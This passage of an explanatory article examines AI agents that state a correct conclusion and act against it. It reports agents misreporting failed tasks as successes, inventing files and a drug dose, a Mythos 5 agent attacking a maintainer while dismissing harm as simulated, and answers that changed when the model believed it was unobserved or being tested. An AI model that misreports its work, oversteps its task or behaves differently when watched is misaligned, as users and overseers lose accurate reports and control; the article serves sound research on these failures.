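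Another Anthropic experiment supports that reading. The company inserted a message from the user reminding the agent that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next turn, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", meaning that the more the agent has recently done towards a plan, the less a contrary statement affects its actions.

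In October, Anthropic applied the same method to AISI's incident. Bot Mutiny reports the results, which are the best evidence so far on how a written conclusion affects an agent's actions. When replayed from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include the thought that its actions might harm real people. When replayed from the middle or the end of the attack, the model stopped by itself 2% of the time, and only 5% of the time when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the developers were real.

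A thought about harm, then, had a large effect before the attack and almost none once it was under way. AISI's experiment started late, after the agent had opened an account and approached the maintainer's project, and that may be the simplest reason why 16 edits had no effect. Momentum also fits Mouseli and Moayedi's finding that earlier history affects a model's commands more than its answers to questions. But the term describes a pattern without explaining it. Both organisations' replays also contain text in which the agent is already misbehaving, and that text may itself make further misbehaviour more likely.

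### What the models' answers are worth

How the six models compare depends on what they were asked. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, all six said yes and frequently attacked anyway. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions, while the other three showed a slight one at most.

Most models also said that the attack would harm a real person regardless of how many edits the summary contained, so they may have been expressing a general view of such attacks more than judging this case. The agents in *SEAM* showed a similar tendency when they answered "stop" on harmless tasks. The finding is stronger for Mythos 5, because its answers changed with the evidence and the gap appeared under both questions.

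But Mythos 5's answers were also unstable, which makes them hard to treat as reports of a fixed belief that the agent then acted against. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that the people running the test would not read the reply. When the model conceded a small chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back what it was doing in 7%.

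All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, but ODCV-Bench, a December 2025 benchmark of outcome-driven constraint violations, suggests that the inconsistency also occurs elsewhere. In its tests, an agent can meet a performance target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Models that had broken such rules later judged their own conduct unethical. These judgments came after the act, so they are weaker evidence of what the models had concluded beforehand than the answers to AISI's questions, which concerned an attack still in progress.

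The environment in the AISI experiments really was simulated. An agent that wrote "this is a simulation" was therefore correct, even if it had no good grounds for saying so, and it might have behaved differently on the real internet. This worry seems minor for Mythos 5, which considered the possibility of simulated responses in only 9% of its runs in the recreated incident and had behaved the same way during the real one. The worry is serious for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs in the broader test that the responses were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison for a similar reason.

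An agent may also behave well because it suspects that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of its runs in the broader test, and the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. The newer models may be less inclined to attack, or they may have held back because they suspected a test, and the AISI researchers decline to choose between these explanations. To explain Mythos 5's behavior, they conjecture that its safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the information about its training needed to check this.

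Anthropic found that adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test that the model had not trained on. This supports the view that training helped, but it does not show how much of the fall in attacks it caused. The size of the fall also depends on the test. In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, far above their rates in AISI's scenarios. Each time the two newer models did so, they had first written that their environment was simulated, so the action was consistent with their last stated conclusion.

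## Agents that diagnose a problem correctly and choose the wrong move

Scams and attacks are hard to score because an agent can usually find some reason to think that the shop is honest or the victim is simulated. Gambling games and stock-control problems involve no moral conflict, and researchers can calculate a good move, so they can check separately whether the agent understood the situation and whether it acted well. These tasks produced the first figures for the knowing-doing gap. However, the agent usually "knows" a fact or a number in these tasks, not what to do, and many of the errors seem to occur when it turns that knowledge into a decision.

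### The bandit task

A multi-armed bandit is a game named after slot machines. The player chooses among several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Pressing the best button found so far is safe, but an untried one may give more.

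A standard solution, the Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithm, gives each button a score. In a common version, the score is

UCB = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The player always presses the button with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. After 11 presses, a button pressed four times gets a bonus of about 1.10 and a button pressed seven times gets about 0.83. An untried button has *n* = 0, so its score counts as infinite, and the player must try every button once before relying on averages.

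Other researchers had already used the term "knowing-doing gap" in 2024 for models that could describe a game but played it badly. To put a number on it, Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the arithmetic was a little off. By that standard, 87% of the model's rationales were correct. Yet with a correct rationale, the model chose the "greedy" button, the best of those it had already tried, 58% of the time and the optimal button only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

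The published example shows where one of these errors arose. The model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It calculated a score of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and gave the untried buttons an infinite score with the note "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

That action follows the model's last stated conclusion. The mistake came earlier, when the model named 1.47 as the highest score even though another score was infinite. The model drew the wrong conclusion from correct numbers, so this isn't strictly a case of acting against a conclusion. Schmied and colleagues checked the numbers and the button press but not the conclusion stated between them, so their figures don't show how many of the other greedy choices came from the same mistake.

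Another of their experiments suggests that the trouble lies mainly in trying new buttons. When the set-up made the model press every button once at the start, Gemma2 27B came close to the performance of the UCB algorithm itself. Left alone, it tried about 65% of the buttons when there were ten and 45% when there were twenty. (The smallest model had a different weakness and tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history.)

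This is an early result on small models. The largest model the researchers tested had 27 billion parameters, and they measured the gap only on that model, which is far less capable than the models companies now use as agents. Newer papers still cite the 87% figure as the standard evidence for the gap.

### A stock problem with hidden causes

In a bandit task, the player sees every reward, and the right choice follows from a short formula. Businesses have to act on much vaguer evidence, and when an agent running one loses money, the loss alone doesn't show whether it misread the situation or responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a test designed to distinguish these two failures.

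The agent manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Customers want about 20 units a week, and each missed sale costs $20. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week. Every unit in the warehouse or in transit costs another $1 a week, so ordering too much is also expensive.

Six hidden conditions change: customer demand, a supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only their symptoms, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Some symptoms are ambiguous by design. For example, canal traffic drops in exactly the same way in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure.

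The simulation moves to the next week only when the agent places an order, which may be for zero units, and writes a rationale for it. Each run therefore contains 26 statements of what the agent thought was happening. A separate language model read each statement and listed the conditions the agent described as a current problem.

The agent's orders never affect the six hidden conditions, so Deb and Krishnan could compare the agent with two other policies run through exactly the same events. The "floor" is a textbook rule that tops the stock up to a fixed level every week and ignores all the symptoms. The reference policy receives only the weekly information that the agent receives. It keeps a probability for every possible state of each hidden condition, updates these with Bayes' rule, samples about 200 possible futures, and picks the action that is cheapest across them. Some earlier tests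 compared agents with a policy that could see hidden information, which makes an agent's lack of information look like bad judgment.

The skill score places the agent's total cost between the two:

skill = (floor cost − agent's cost) / (floor cost − reference cost)

Suppose the floor, a rule that ignores every symptom, costs $10,000 and the reference policy costs $6,000. An agent that spends $7,520 saves $2,480 of a possible $4,000 and scores 0.62. An agent that spends $10,920 spends $920 more than the floor and scores −0.23. These are the average scores of the best and worst of the four models tested, each run once on 50 scenarios.

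| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average skill score | Scenarios in which it beat the floor | Ran out of stock in problem weeks it diagnosed | Ran out of stock in problem weeks it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% | 11% |

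All four models noticed 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began. Their costs still differed enormously, and the two models with negative scores were slightly quicker to name a problem than the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the floor in more than half of the scenarios and had a median score of 0.15, but a few very expensive runs lowered its average.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents fail mostly in choosing actions, not in working out what is happening. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the grader checks whether the agent named the right problem, not whether it judged correctly how bad the problem was or how long it would last. The reference policy is also given, for example, the exact odds that port congestion will continue for another week, while the agent is given only a verbal description of how the port behaves. Deb and Krishnan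 disclose this advantage, but some of the agent's shortfall may still come from missing information.

The detection score also ignores false alarms. An agent that named all six problems every week would get a perfect score and might then waste money on problems that didn't exist. The results still show that noticing trouble promptly was far from enough to handle it well.

### Doing too little and doing too much

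In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised port congestion in week 16 and skipped its next sea order. By week 22 its warehouse had been empty for two weeks. It still ordered nothing, and wrote that it already had "a very large pipeline" of 104 units in transit, that more orders would only add to it, and that port waits were still long. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed, and it went four weeks in a row without stock, each costing between $660 and $823. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port had cleared.

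DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It diagnosed the closure correctly, but then locked in its freight rate for four weeks, flew units in, and ordered 80 more by sea, although 117 were already on the way and customers wanted only about 20 a week. By the time the canal reopened, the agent had committed the money, and it finished with a score of −1.45.

Neither agent acted against a conclusion about what to do. Claude Sonnet 5 argued that it shouldn't order, and it didn't. Its argument was bad because the agent counted trapped goods as available. That error occurred between the diagnosis and the decision, much like the one in the bandit example.

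It is also hard to tell which responses were wrong. Deb and Krishnan criticise GPT-5.4 for using protective measures too little. In 63% of the scenarios with serious quality problems, for instance, it never paid for an inspection, although it named the problem in its rationales. An inspection costs $40 and rescues about 70% of the defective units. At the worst defect rate of 6%, a batch of 20 units contains 1.2 defective ones on average, so an inspection rescues 0.84 of a unit. That saves about $13 in repair charges and at most $17 in missed sales, or about $30 in total, which is less than the inspection costs. Skipping the inspection was therefore the right decision for a batch of that size. GPT-5.4 also had the best overall score.

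The evidence against Claude Sonnet 5 is stronger. In each of the nine scenarios where it did worse than the floor, its air freight spending alone exceeded the whole loss. About nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption, so the model was mostly overpaying to deal with real problems.

Deb and Krishnan also calculate a "knowing-doing rate", the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the agent still ran out of stock. In scenarios with long-lasting port congestion and rising demand, the rate was 34% to 43%. This rate overstates how often agents fail to act on what they know, partly because a serious disruption is both easier to notice than a mild one and more likely to empty the shelves. All four models ran out of stock more often in the problem weeks they diagnosed than in those they missed, and severity is a more plausible explanation than the diagnosis itself.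 A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks before the agent had any reason for concern.

The rate doesn't rank the models sensibly. In these same scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate (43%) and the best skill score (0.70), while Grok 4.5 had the lowest rate (34%) and a score of −0.24. An agent can keep its shelves full by spending far more than the missed sales would have cost. The researchers acknowledge all these problems and don't use the rate to compare models. The skill score is the better measure because it penalizes both kinds of mistake.

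### What a belief is worth in a game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measures the effect of this gap in a simpler setting. In the main test, a model and an opponent each choose action A or B at the same time, over several rounds. The prompt lists the payoffs and all previous moves. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which the model has to estimate from the history.

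Once the model has estimated how often its opponent plays each move, it can find its own best move with simple arithmetic. Suppose it believes the opponent plays A 70% of the time and B the rest of the time. If playing A scores 2 points against A and 8 against B, the expected score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 points. If playing B scores 5 against A and 4 against B, the expected score is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 points, so the model should play B.

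The researchers trained a probe to read the model's belief about the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it moved. They compared the model's expected payoff with the payoff from always choosing the best move according to that belief. Across three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b), following the belief would have earned more in about 95% of games.

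The 95% exaggerates the problem. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the model's payoff from the probabilities it gave to both moves. A model that gave the right move a 97% probability would therefore earn slightly less than a player who always picked it, and the game would count towards the 95%. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, and acting on the decoded belief would have recovered 96.2% of the rest. They report that the gap remains when they count only the model's most likely move.

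It is less certain whether the decoded information is the model's belief. A simple predictor that saw only the raw game history estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, so the probe may be picking up a tally of past moves that the model had stored but never turned into an estimate. The researchers partly address this by showing the same pattern when they asked the models directly for the opponent's probabilities and calculated the best reply to the answer. However, the models gave those estimates in response to a question, and may not have formed them until asked.

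Part of Llama 3.1 70B's poor play came from a bias toward the letter A, not from its beliefs about the opponent. The model often gave the best move a probability above 0.9 when that move was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. It still favoured A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt weakened this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

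Sobotka and colleagues also pushed the models' internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent. In these games, this shifted the choice of action in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The internal information therefore influences the move somewhat, but not reliably.

These results don't involve a written conclusion, because the prompt told the models to answer with a single letter. They had no room to write down an estimate or multiply it by the payoffs, and a person forced to answer instantly might also do badly. Newer models do much better at the simplest version. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best reply to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games. The figure rose to 28.1% with three actions, which suggests that the arithmetic is a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could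 reason in writing before they answered, mostly lost the preference for a particular letter.

### Agents that report success after a failure

An agent can also correctly identify a problem in its own work, such as a file it couldn't open, and then report to the user as if everything had gone well. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that contained this kind of obstacle. The right move is obvious and easy, because the agent only has to say what went wrong.

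When the tool for reading files was broken, agents gave an answer without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of runs on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the file opened but didn't contain the information they needed, the average was 76%. Some tasks asked the agent to download a document that didn't exist. In 45% of those runs, the agent made up the document, saved it as a file and gave no hint that it was invented. GPT-5 never did this in those tasks. It often wrote a substitute file, but it labelled the contents as synthetic.

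Some run logs record the failure explicitly. One agent searched for a patient's dose of the blood thinner Xarelto and the log showed "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. It covers every run in which the final report presents the task as successful when the record shows it failed. At least three kinds of behaviour fit. An agent may overlook the error message and answer from general knowledge. It may write that it has no data and then supply a number anyway, which comes close to a strict case of acting against a stated conclusion. Or it may deliberately deceive by hiding the failure. The published rates combine all three, so they can't show how common each is.

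The researchers' follow-up experiments on three of the models give some support to the idea that many of these reports are lapses. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to mention a problem. Removing this requirement cut the share of unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which requires an intent to mislead. Training may reward answers that look complete, and agents may treat a one-line error message as a minor glitch.

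Invented files are harder to dismiss as slips, because making and using one takes several steps that look deliberate. Some agents wrote a whole medical record or policy report, saved it under the requested name, and then opened and analysed it as if it were the original. When the researchers removed the follow-up task, so that the agent only had to download the document, two of the three models invented files slightly more often and the third did so just as often. An agent could still invent a file because the task seems to call for one, and then lose track of where it came from. Only the reasoning trace could show that the agent planned to conceal the failure, and the study doesn't count how often traces contain such a plan.

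Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem reduced the share of runs that ended in a misleading report from 64–83% to 25–50%, depending on the model. The agents were therefore often able to report the failure. But misleading reports in at least a quarter of runs, despite an explicit instruction to be honest, are a serious failure whatever the cause.

### How large a share of failures these are

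The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), a study of systems in which several agents divide up a task. Its classification scheme, MAST, sorts failures into 14 types. One is "reasoning-action mismatch", which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) defines as a contradiction between the agent's stated reasoning and its actions. This type made up 13.2% of the failures in more than 1,600 records from seven systems, according to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). Only needless repetition of steps was more common, at 15.7%.

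This figure is a share of failures, not of all runs, so it doesn't show how often a typical agent contradicts itself. The records also come from older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and a language model did much of the labelling.

The category is also broad. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a newer classification for agents that don't share a workspace, matches two of its types, "undrawn conclusion" and "asserted capability", to this single MAST type. Undrawn conclusions, like the one in the Gemma2 example, aren't strict cases, so the strict share is probably well below 13.2%.

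## Weakness of will as an explanation

Philosophers use the Greek word *akrasia*, or weakness of will, for acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment about which option is better overall, even if that judgment is foolish. If language model agents can be akratic, an agent could call a payment a mistake and still make it without having a hidden goal or lacking any knowledge. But philosophers disagree about whether akrasia happens and what it consists of, and their theories apply to different agents.

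### Socrates: nobody knowingly does worse

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates describes the common opinion that someone can know what is best and still do something else because pleasure, fear or love overcomes him. People who hold this opinion treat knowledge like a slave that any other force can drag about.

Socrates argues that this is absurd. He gets his listeners to agree that "good" ultimately means pleasant and "bad" means painful, then swaps the words. "He did a bad thing, knowing it was bad, because pleasure overcame him" becomes "because the good overcame him". This can only mean that the man accepted a larger amount of bad in return for a smaller amount of good. Nobody would knowingly make that trade, so he must have misjudged the amounts. Pleasures, like objects, look bigger from close up, which is why people need an "art of measurement". Socrates concludes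 that being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and that nobody who knows or even believes that a better action is available will carry on with the worse one.

The word swap works only if every good is an amount of pleasure. The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached much the same conclusion without that assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains. For Hare, "I ought to do this" entails the command "Let me do this", and sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out if one can. Someone who said "I ought to do this" and didn't do it was therefore either unable to do it or didn't really mean "ought". He may have used the word in what Hare calls an "inverted-commas" sense, to report what most people would say.

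Some agent failures fit Socrates' account well. In the bandit game, Gemma2 27B worked out the scores correctly and then named the wrong one as the highest, which is a failure of measurement. A model trained on human writing may also use "should" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, writing "this should be reported" because people usually write that at such a point.

Neither theory explains the strict cases, though. The invented shopping agent writes that a protection plan must come out of the basket and then buys it. Socrates would have to say that the agent no longer believed this when it bought the plan, and Hare that it never meant what it wrote. The only evidence for either claim is the purchase. If we infer every judgment from the action, we can't explain why an action and a written judgment differ.

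### Aristotle: knowledge that is not in use

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, asks in what sense the akratic, or weak-willed, person knows better. He says that people can have knowledge without using it. In his example, a man knows that dry food is good for everyone and that a certain kind of food is dry, but he either doesn't know that the food in front of him is of that kind or isn't using that knowledge. Aristotle adds that someone who is asleep, mad or drunk has knowledge in one sense and lacks it in another, and that anger and sexual appetite put people in a similar condition.

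One objection is that weak-willed people can often say exactly what they ought to do. Aristotle replies that they are only saying the words, as a drunk man may recite poetry.

Aristotle's account fits the *SEAM* results, in which models that had read the crucial fact several screens earlier usually failed to use it and missed the harm when they had to confirm the action. In *ScamWorld*, an agent noted that the fee to release a bonus was larger than the bonus, and proceeded anyway. This reverses Aristotle's example, because the agent had the particular fact but failed to apply the general rule that nobody should pay more for a bonus than it is worth.

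Researchers can test whether a model is "only talking" by changing its words and seeing whether its actions change. In Anthropic's replays, adding a thought about harm to Mythos 5's early reasoning prevented most of the attacks, so the words did affect what it did. A different edit later in the attack hardly changed anything. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can use a piece of information at one moment and not at another. Aristotle attributes this change to passion, which has no obvious counterpart in a model.

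Aristotle also distinguishes people who deliberate and then ignore their conclusion from excitable people who never deliberate. Only an agent of the first kind can act against a stated conclusion. An agent that writes "Basket ready, going to checkout" and then pays is of the second kind, because it didn't deliberate about whether to pay.

### Davidson: three claims that seem to conflict

A person can show weakness of will while thinking clearly. Davidson (1970), in *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, describes lying in bed and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong and getting up may spoil his sleep, so he judges that it would be better to stay in bed. He gets up and brushes them anyway, because he can't shake off the feeling that he ought to. He acts from a sense of duty, against both pleasure and his better judgment. This example fits agents better than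 gluttony does, because agents that go ahead after raising a concern often cite the user's request.

Davidson says that a person does *x* akratically if he does it intentionally, believes that he could do *y* instead, and judges that *y* would be better, all things considered. The difficulty is that three claims all seem true:

1. If someone wants to do *x* more than *y* and believes he is free to do either, he will intentionally do *x* if he intentionally does either.
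2. If someone judges that it would be better to do *x* than *y*, he wants to do *x* more than *y*.
3. Akratic actions exist.

The first two together seem to imply that nobody intentionally does what he judges to be worse, which contradicts the third. Davidson keeps all three by distinguishing two kinds of judgment.

He begins by supposing that a falling barometer means it will almost certainly rain, and that a red evening sky means it almost certainly won't. On an evening with both, these rules give contradictory forecasts. He resolves the contradiction by treating likelihood as a relation between a forecast and some evidence. The falling barometer is then evidence for rain and the red sky is evidence for dry weather, but neither alone settles the forecast.

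Davidson treats reasons for action in the same way. He writes

pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*)

to mean that reason *r* counts in favour of *a* over *b*, where "pf" stands for *prima facie*, "at first sight". For the shopping agent, the fact that the user never asked for a protection plan favours removing it, while the user's wish for a quick purchase favours paying now. An all-things-considered judgment has the same form, except that *r* becomes *e*, everything the person thinks relevant:

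pf(*a* is better than *b*, *e*)

This is still a statement about what the reasons support. It does not entail the unconditional judgment "*a* is better than *b*", and Davidson argues that only unconditional judgments lead directly to intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a detective who sees that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard did it. The akratic person judges that all his reasons together favour *a*, but then unconditionally prefers *b* and does it. He is irrational, though he doesn't contradict himself, because he breaks Davidson's principle of continence, the rule that one should do what all one's available reasons support. He has a reason for doing *b*, but none for letting it outweigh his better reasons for *a*.

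These distinctions help in reading an agent's log. The *ScamWorld* agent that questioned sending a deposit to a private owner had stated one reason against paying but no overall verdict. "It has to come out before I pay" is an unconditional judgment. Mythos 5's remark that uploading to the real PyPI would be unacceptable applies only if the site is real. The model then decided that the site was probably simulated, so the remark no longer applied.

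But Davidson's solution fails for the clearest cases. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sam needs a clear head in the morning but is deep into a bottle of wine. He says outright that it would be best to stop, but he keeps drinking. Davidson has to deny that Sam has reached an unconditional judgment, which many later philosophers find implausible. Davidson would have to say the same about the shopping agent.

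The first claim is easier to give up for a language model. If "wanting one action more" means that the policy gives it a higher probability, then an agent that wants to remove the plan more than to pay will still sometimes pay, because the program samples each action from those probabilities. This removes the paradox, but the payment is then a result of chance rather than weakness of will.

Researchers can test whether an agent acted against its stated conclusion by chance by repeating the run from the same point. If the agent takes the rejected action only occasionally, chance can explain it. If it usually takes that action, its policy favours what its written conclusion rejects. Chance can't explain why Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs despite the researchers' 16 edits, although the model may have revised its conclusion during the runs.

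### Holton: broken resolutions and the office shop

In 1999 the philosopher Richard Holton argued that weakness of will, as most people understand it, is a failure to stick to a resolution. He describes a resolution as an intention formed to resist a desire the person expects to feel later. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, because she knows she will feel lazy. On Tuesday she feels lazy and stays at home. On Holton's account she is weak-willed, even if she now thinks that staying at home is best. If she had broken her leg, she would have had a good reason to give up the run. In his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to defeat.

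This account is easier to apply to agents in one respect, because a plan in a log is easier to identify than a sincere judgment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an apparent example. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit.

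Customers talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Claudius dropped a plan, but it may have forgotten it. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius relied on notes, and Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial challenges. Claudius could have revised the plan only if it was in the model's context when it issued the next code, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it was.

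The plan may not have been a resolution either. The runner expects to feel lazy, but nothing in Anthropic's account shows that Claudius expected customers to press for discounts and made the plan to guard against that. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to grant users' requests. If so, the same tendency could have led Claudius to make the plan when an employee argued against discounts and to abandon it when customers wanted them.

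The *DECEPTICON* agent that gave in to a "HOT DEAL" pop-up fits Holton's definition better. It responded to a sales trick by resolving to look for alternatives first, then abandoned that resolution because of the same trick. This happened within one stretch of reasoning, so lost notes can't explain it. Although the agent changed its mind before acting, it was weak-willed by Holton's definition.

Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, doubts that breaking a resolution is irrational in itself. He imagines a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves never to eat dessert, then reconsiders and decides to enjoy himself more. Breaking that resolution is sensible. Holton can reply that his definition covers only unreasonable revisions, but then someone has to judge whether each revision is reasonable. Anyone who reads an agent's log has to make the same judgment when the agent departs from a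 conclusion it stated.

The philosopher Alison McIntyre compares two ways of breaking a resolution. One person admits that she is doing the wrong thing, while another persuades himself that the resolution was mistaken. McIntyre argues that the first is usually more rational. The first is also preferable in language model agents, because a supervisor can spot an objection that the agent overrode more easily than one it argued away.

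### Did the agent believe what it wrote?

Akrasia, or weakness of will, requires acting against a judgment one sincerely holds. Tenenbaum asks why anyone should trust what people say about their judgments more than what they do. Perhaps they change their minds just before acting and change them back afterwards.

He answers with the example of a divorce lawyer who tells friends at a party an intimate story about a famous client. She knows this is unfair to the client and could end her career, she has resisted the temptation many times, and she immediately regrets telling the story. The simpler explanation is that she acted against her judgment. If she had changed her mind instead, she would have abandoned a settled, well-founded view for reasons she could see were bad, and then returned to it without learning anything new.

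The argument depends on the lawyer's judgment being stable, and Mythos 5's wasn't. The longer it attacked, the more often its output described the target as simulated. The *ScamWorld* agents look more like the lawyer, because they recognised nearly all the sites that had deceived them, though only when asked in separate runs.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if they weren't. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised almost every scam site when asked but fell for about a third of them during tasks. On Schwitzgebel's view, describing this mixed record may be better than saying simply that the model did or didn't believe the sites were scams. The model would then only partly meet the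 first condition of akrasia.

The opposing view, intellectualism, ties belief to speech and conscious judgment, so people whose behaviour conflicts with their words believe what they say. Marley-Payne rejects this view in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* but describes an argument for it, that only linguistic and conscious processes are sophisticated enough to involve beliefs. If intellectualism applied to agents, they would believe their warnings and could show weakness of will by acting against them. But the argument gives little reason to infer an agent's beliefs from its words rather than its actions, because the model generates its clicks and payments as text too.

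In 2008, the philosopher Tamar Gendler proposed another way to describe such conflicts. A visitor on a glass walkway above a canyon believes it is safe but still trembles. Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an "alief", an automatic bundle of impressions, feelings and impulses triggered by how a situation looks. An agent might likewise believe that a shop is fraudulent while a familiar checkout page triggers the usual response of paying.

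If something like alief drives the action, changing how a situation looks without changing the facts should change what the agent does. Llama 3.1 70B showed an effect of this kind in a simple strategy game, where it favoured whichever move was called "A". The scam sites that fooled the most models also looked like ordinary shops, though they may just have been harder to recognise as scams. These results don't show that the models had feelings, which are part of alief as Gendler defines it.

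A more sceptical view is that a model's statements are role-play. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, so "I think this is a scam" is what the character would say and may not express a belief the model holds. This is plausible because some of the first-person statements models make are false. On 1 April 2025, for example, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. It later explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting with the security staff that had never happened.

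Suppose an agent calls a site a scam and then pays it. If the model was only playing a role when it gave the warning, it didn't act against a conviction of its own by paying, though the user loses just as much money. But a careful assistant who calls a site a scam wouldn't normally pay it, so anyone who holds the role-play view still has to explain why the model plays the character so inconsistently.

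### Intention, freedom and desire

The other conditions of akrasia are easier to assess if they are about how an agent functions rather than what it experiences. Many agents act intentionally in this limited sense, because they name the button they are about to press and give a reason for pressing it.

Freedom is harder to establish. One practical test is whether the agent would have acted differently if given a reason to. Mythos 5 usually stopped its attack when researchers told it not to attack, so it was able to stop. But it responded only to the instruction, not to the reasons behind it, which is at best a limited kind of freedom. Davidson also requires the person to believe that an alternative is open, and an agent that never considers stopping may not meet that condition, even if its harness would let it stop.

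Competing desire is the least supported part of the comparison with human weakness of will. A trained tendency to finish tasks could play the role that hunger or laziness plays in people. But often the only evidence of this tendency is the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so saying that the agent acted against its conclusion because it wanted to finish explains nothing more. Researchers would need separate evidence, such as whether changing the training changes the behaviour.

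Davidson distinguishes how akrasia is possible from what causes it. For the causes he refers to psychology, mentioning self-deception and overpowering desires. His theory can therefore help describe what an agent did, but someone still has to find out why the agent did it.

### The Akrasia Benchmark

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, tries to measure akrasia, or weakness of will, in language models. Researchers often worry that a misbehaving model is "scheming", meaning that it is secretly pursuing its own goal. Yang suggests that some apparent scheming may instead be many small lapses in which a model fails to follow its own judgment.

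His benchmark has 132 questions about simple facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions. It presents each one in four ways:

- **Baseline:** the plain question, such as what the capital of France is.
- **Synonym:** the same question in different words.
- **Temporal:** the same question after about 250 tokens of filler text.
- **Temptation:** the question with some pressure towards a wrong answer. This may be a claim that many people say London, a multiple-choice list with a decoy, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?"

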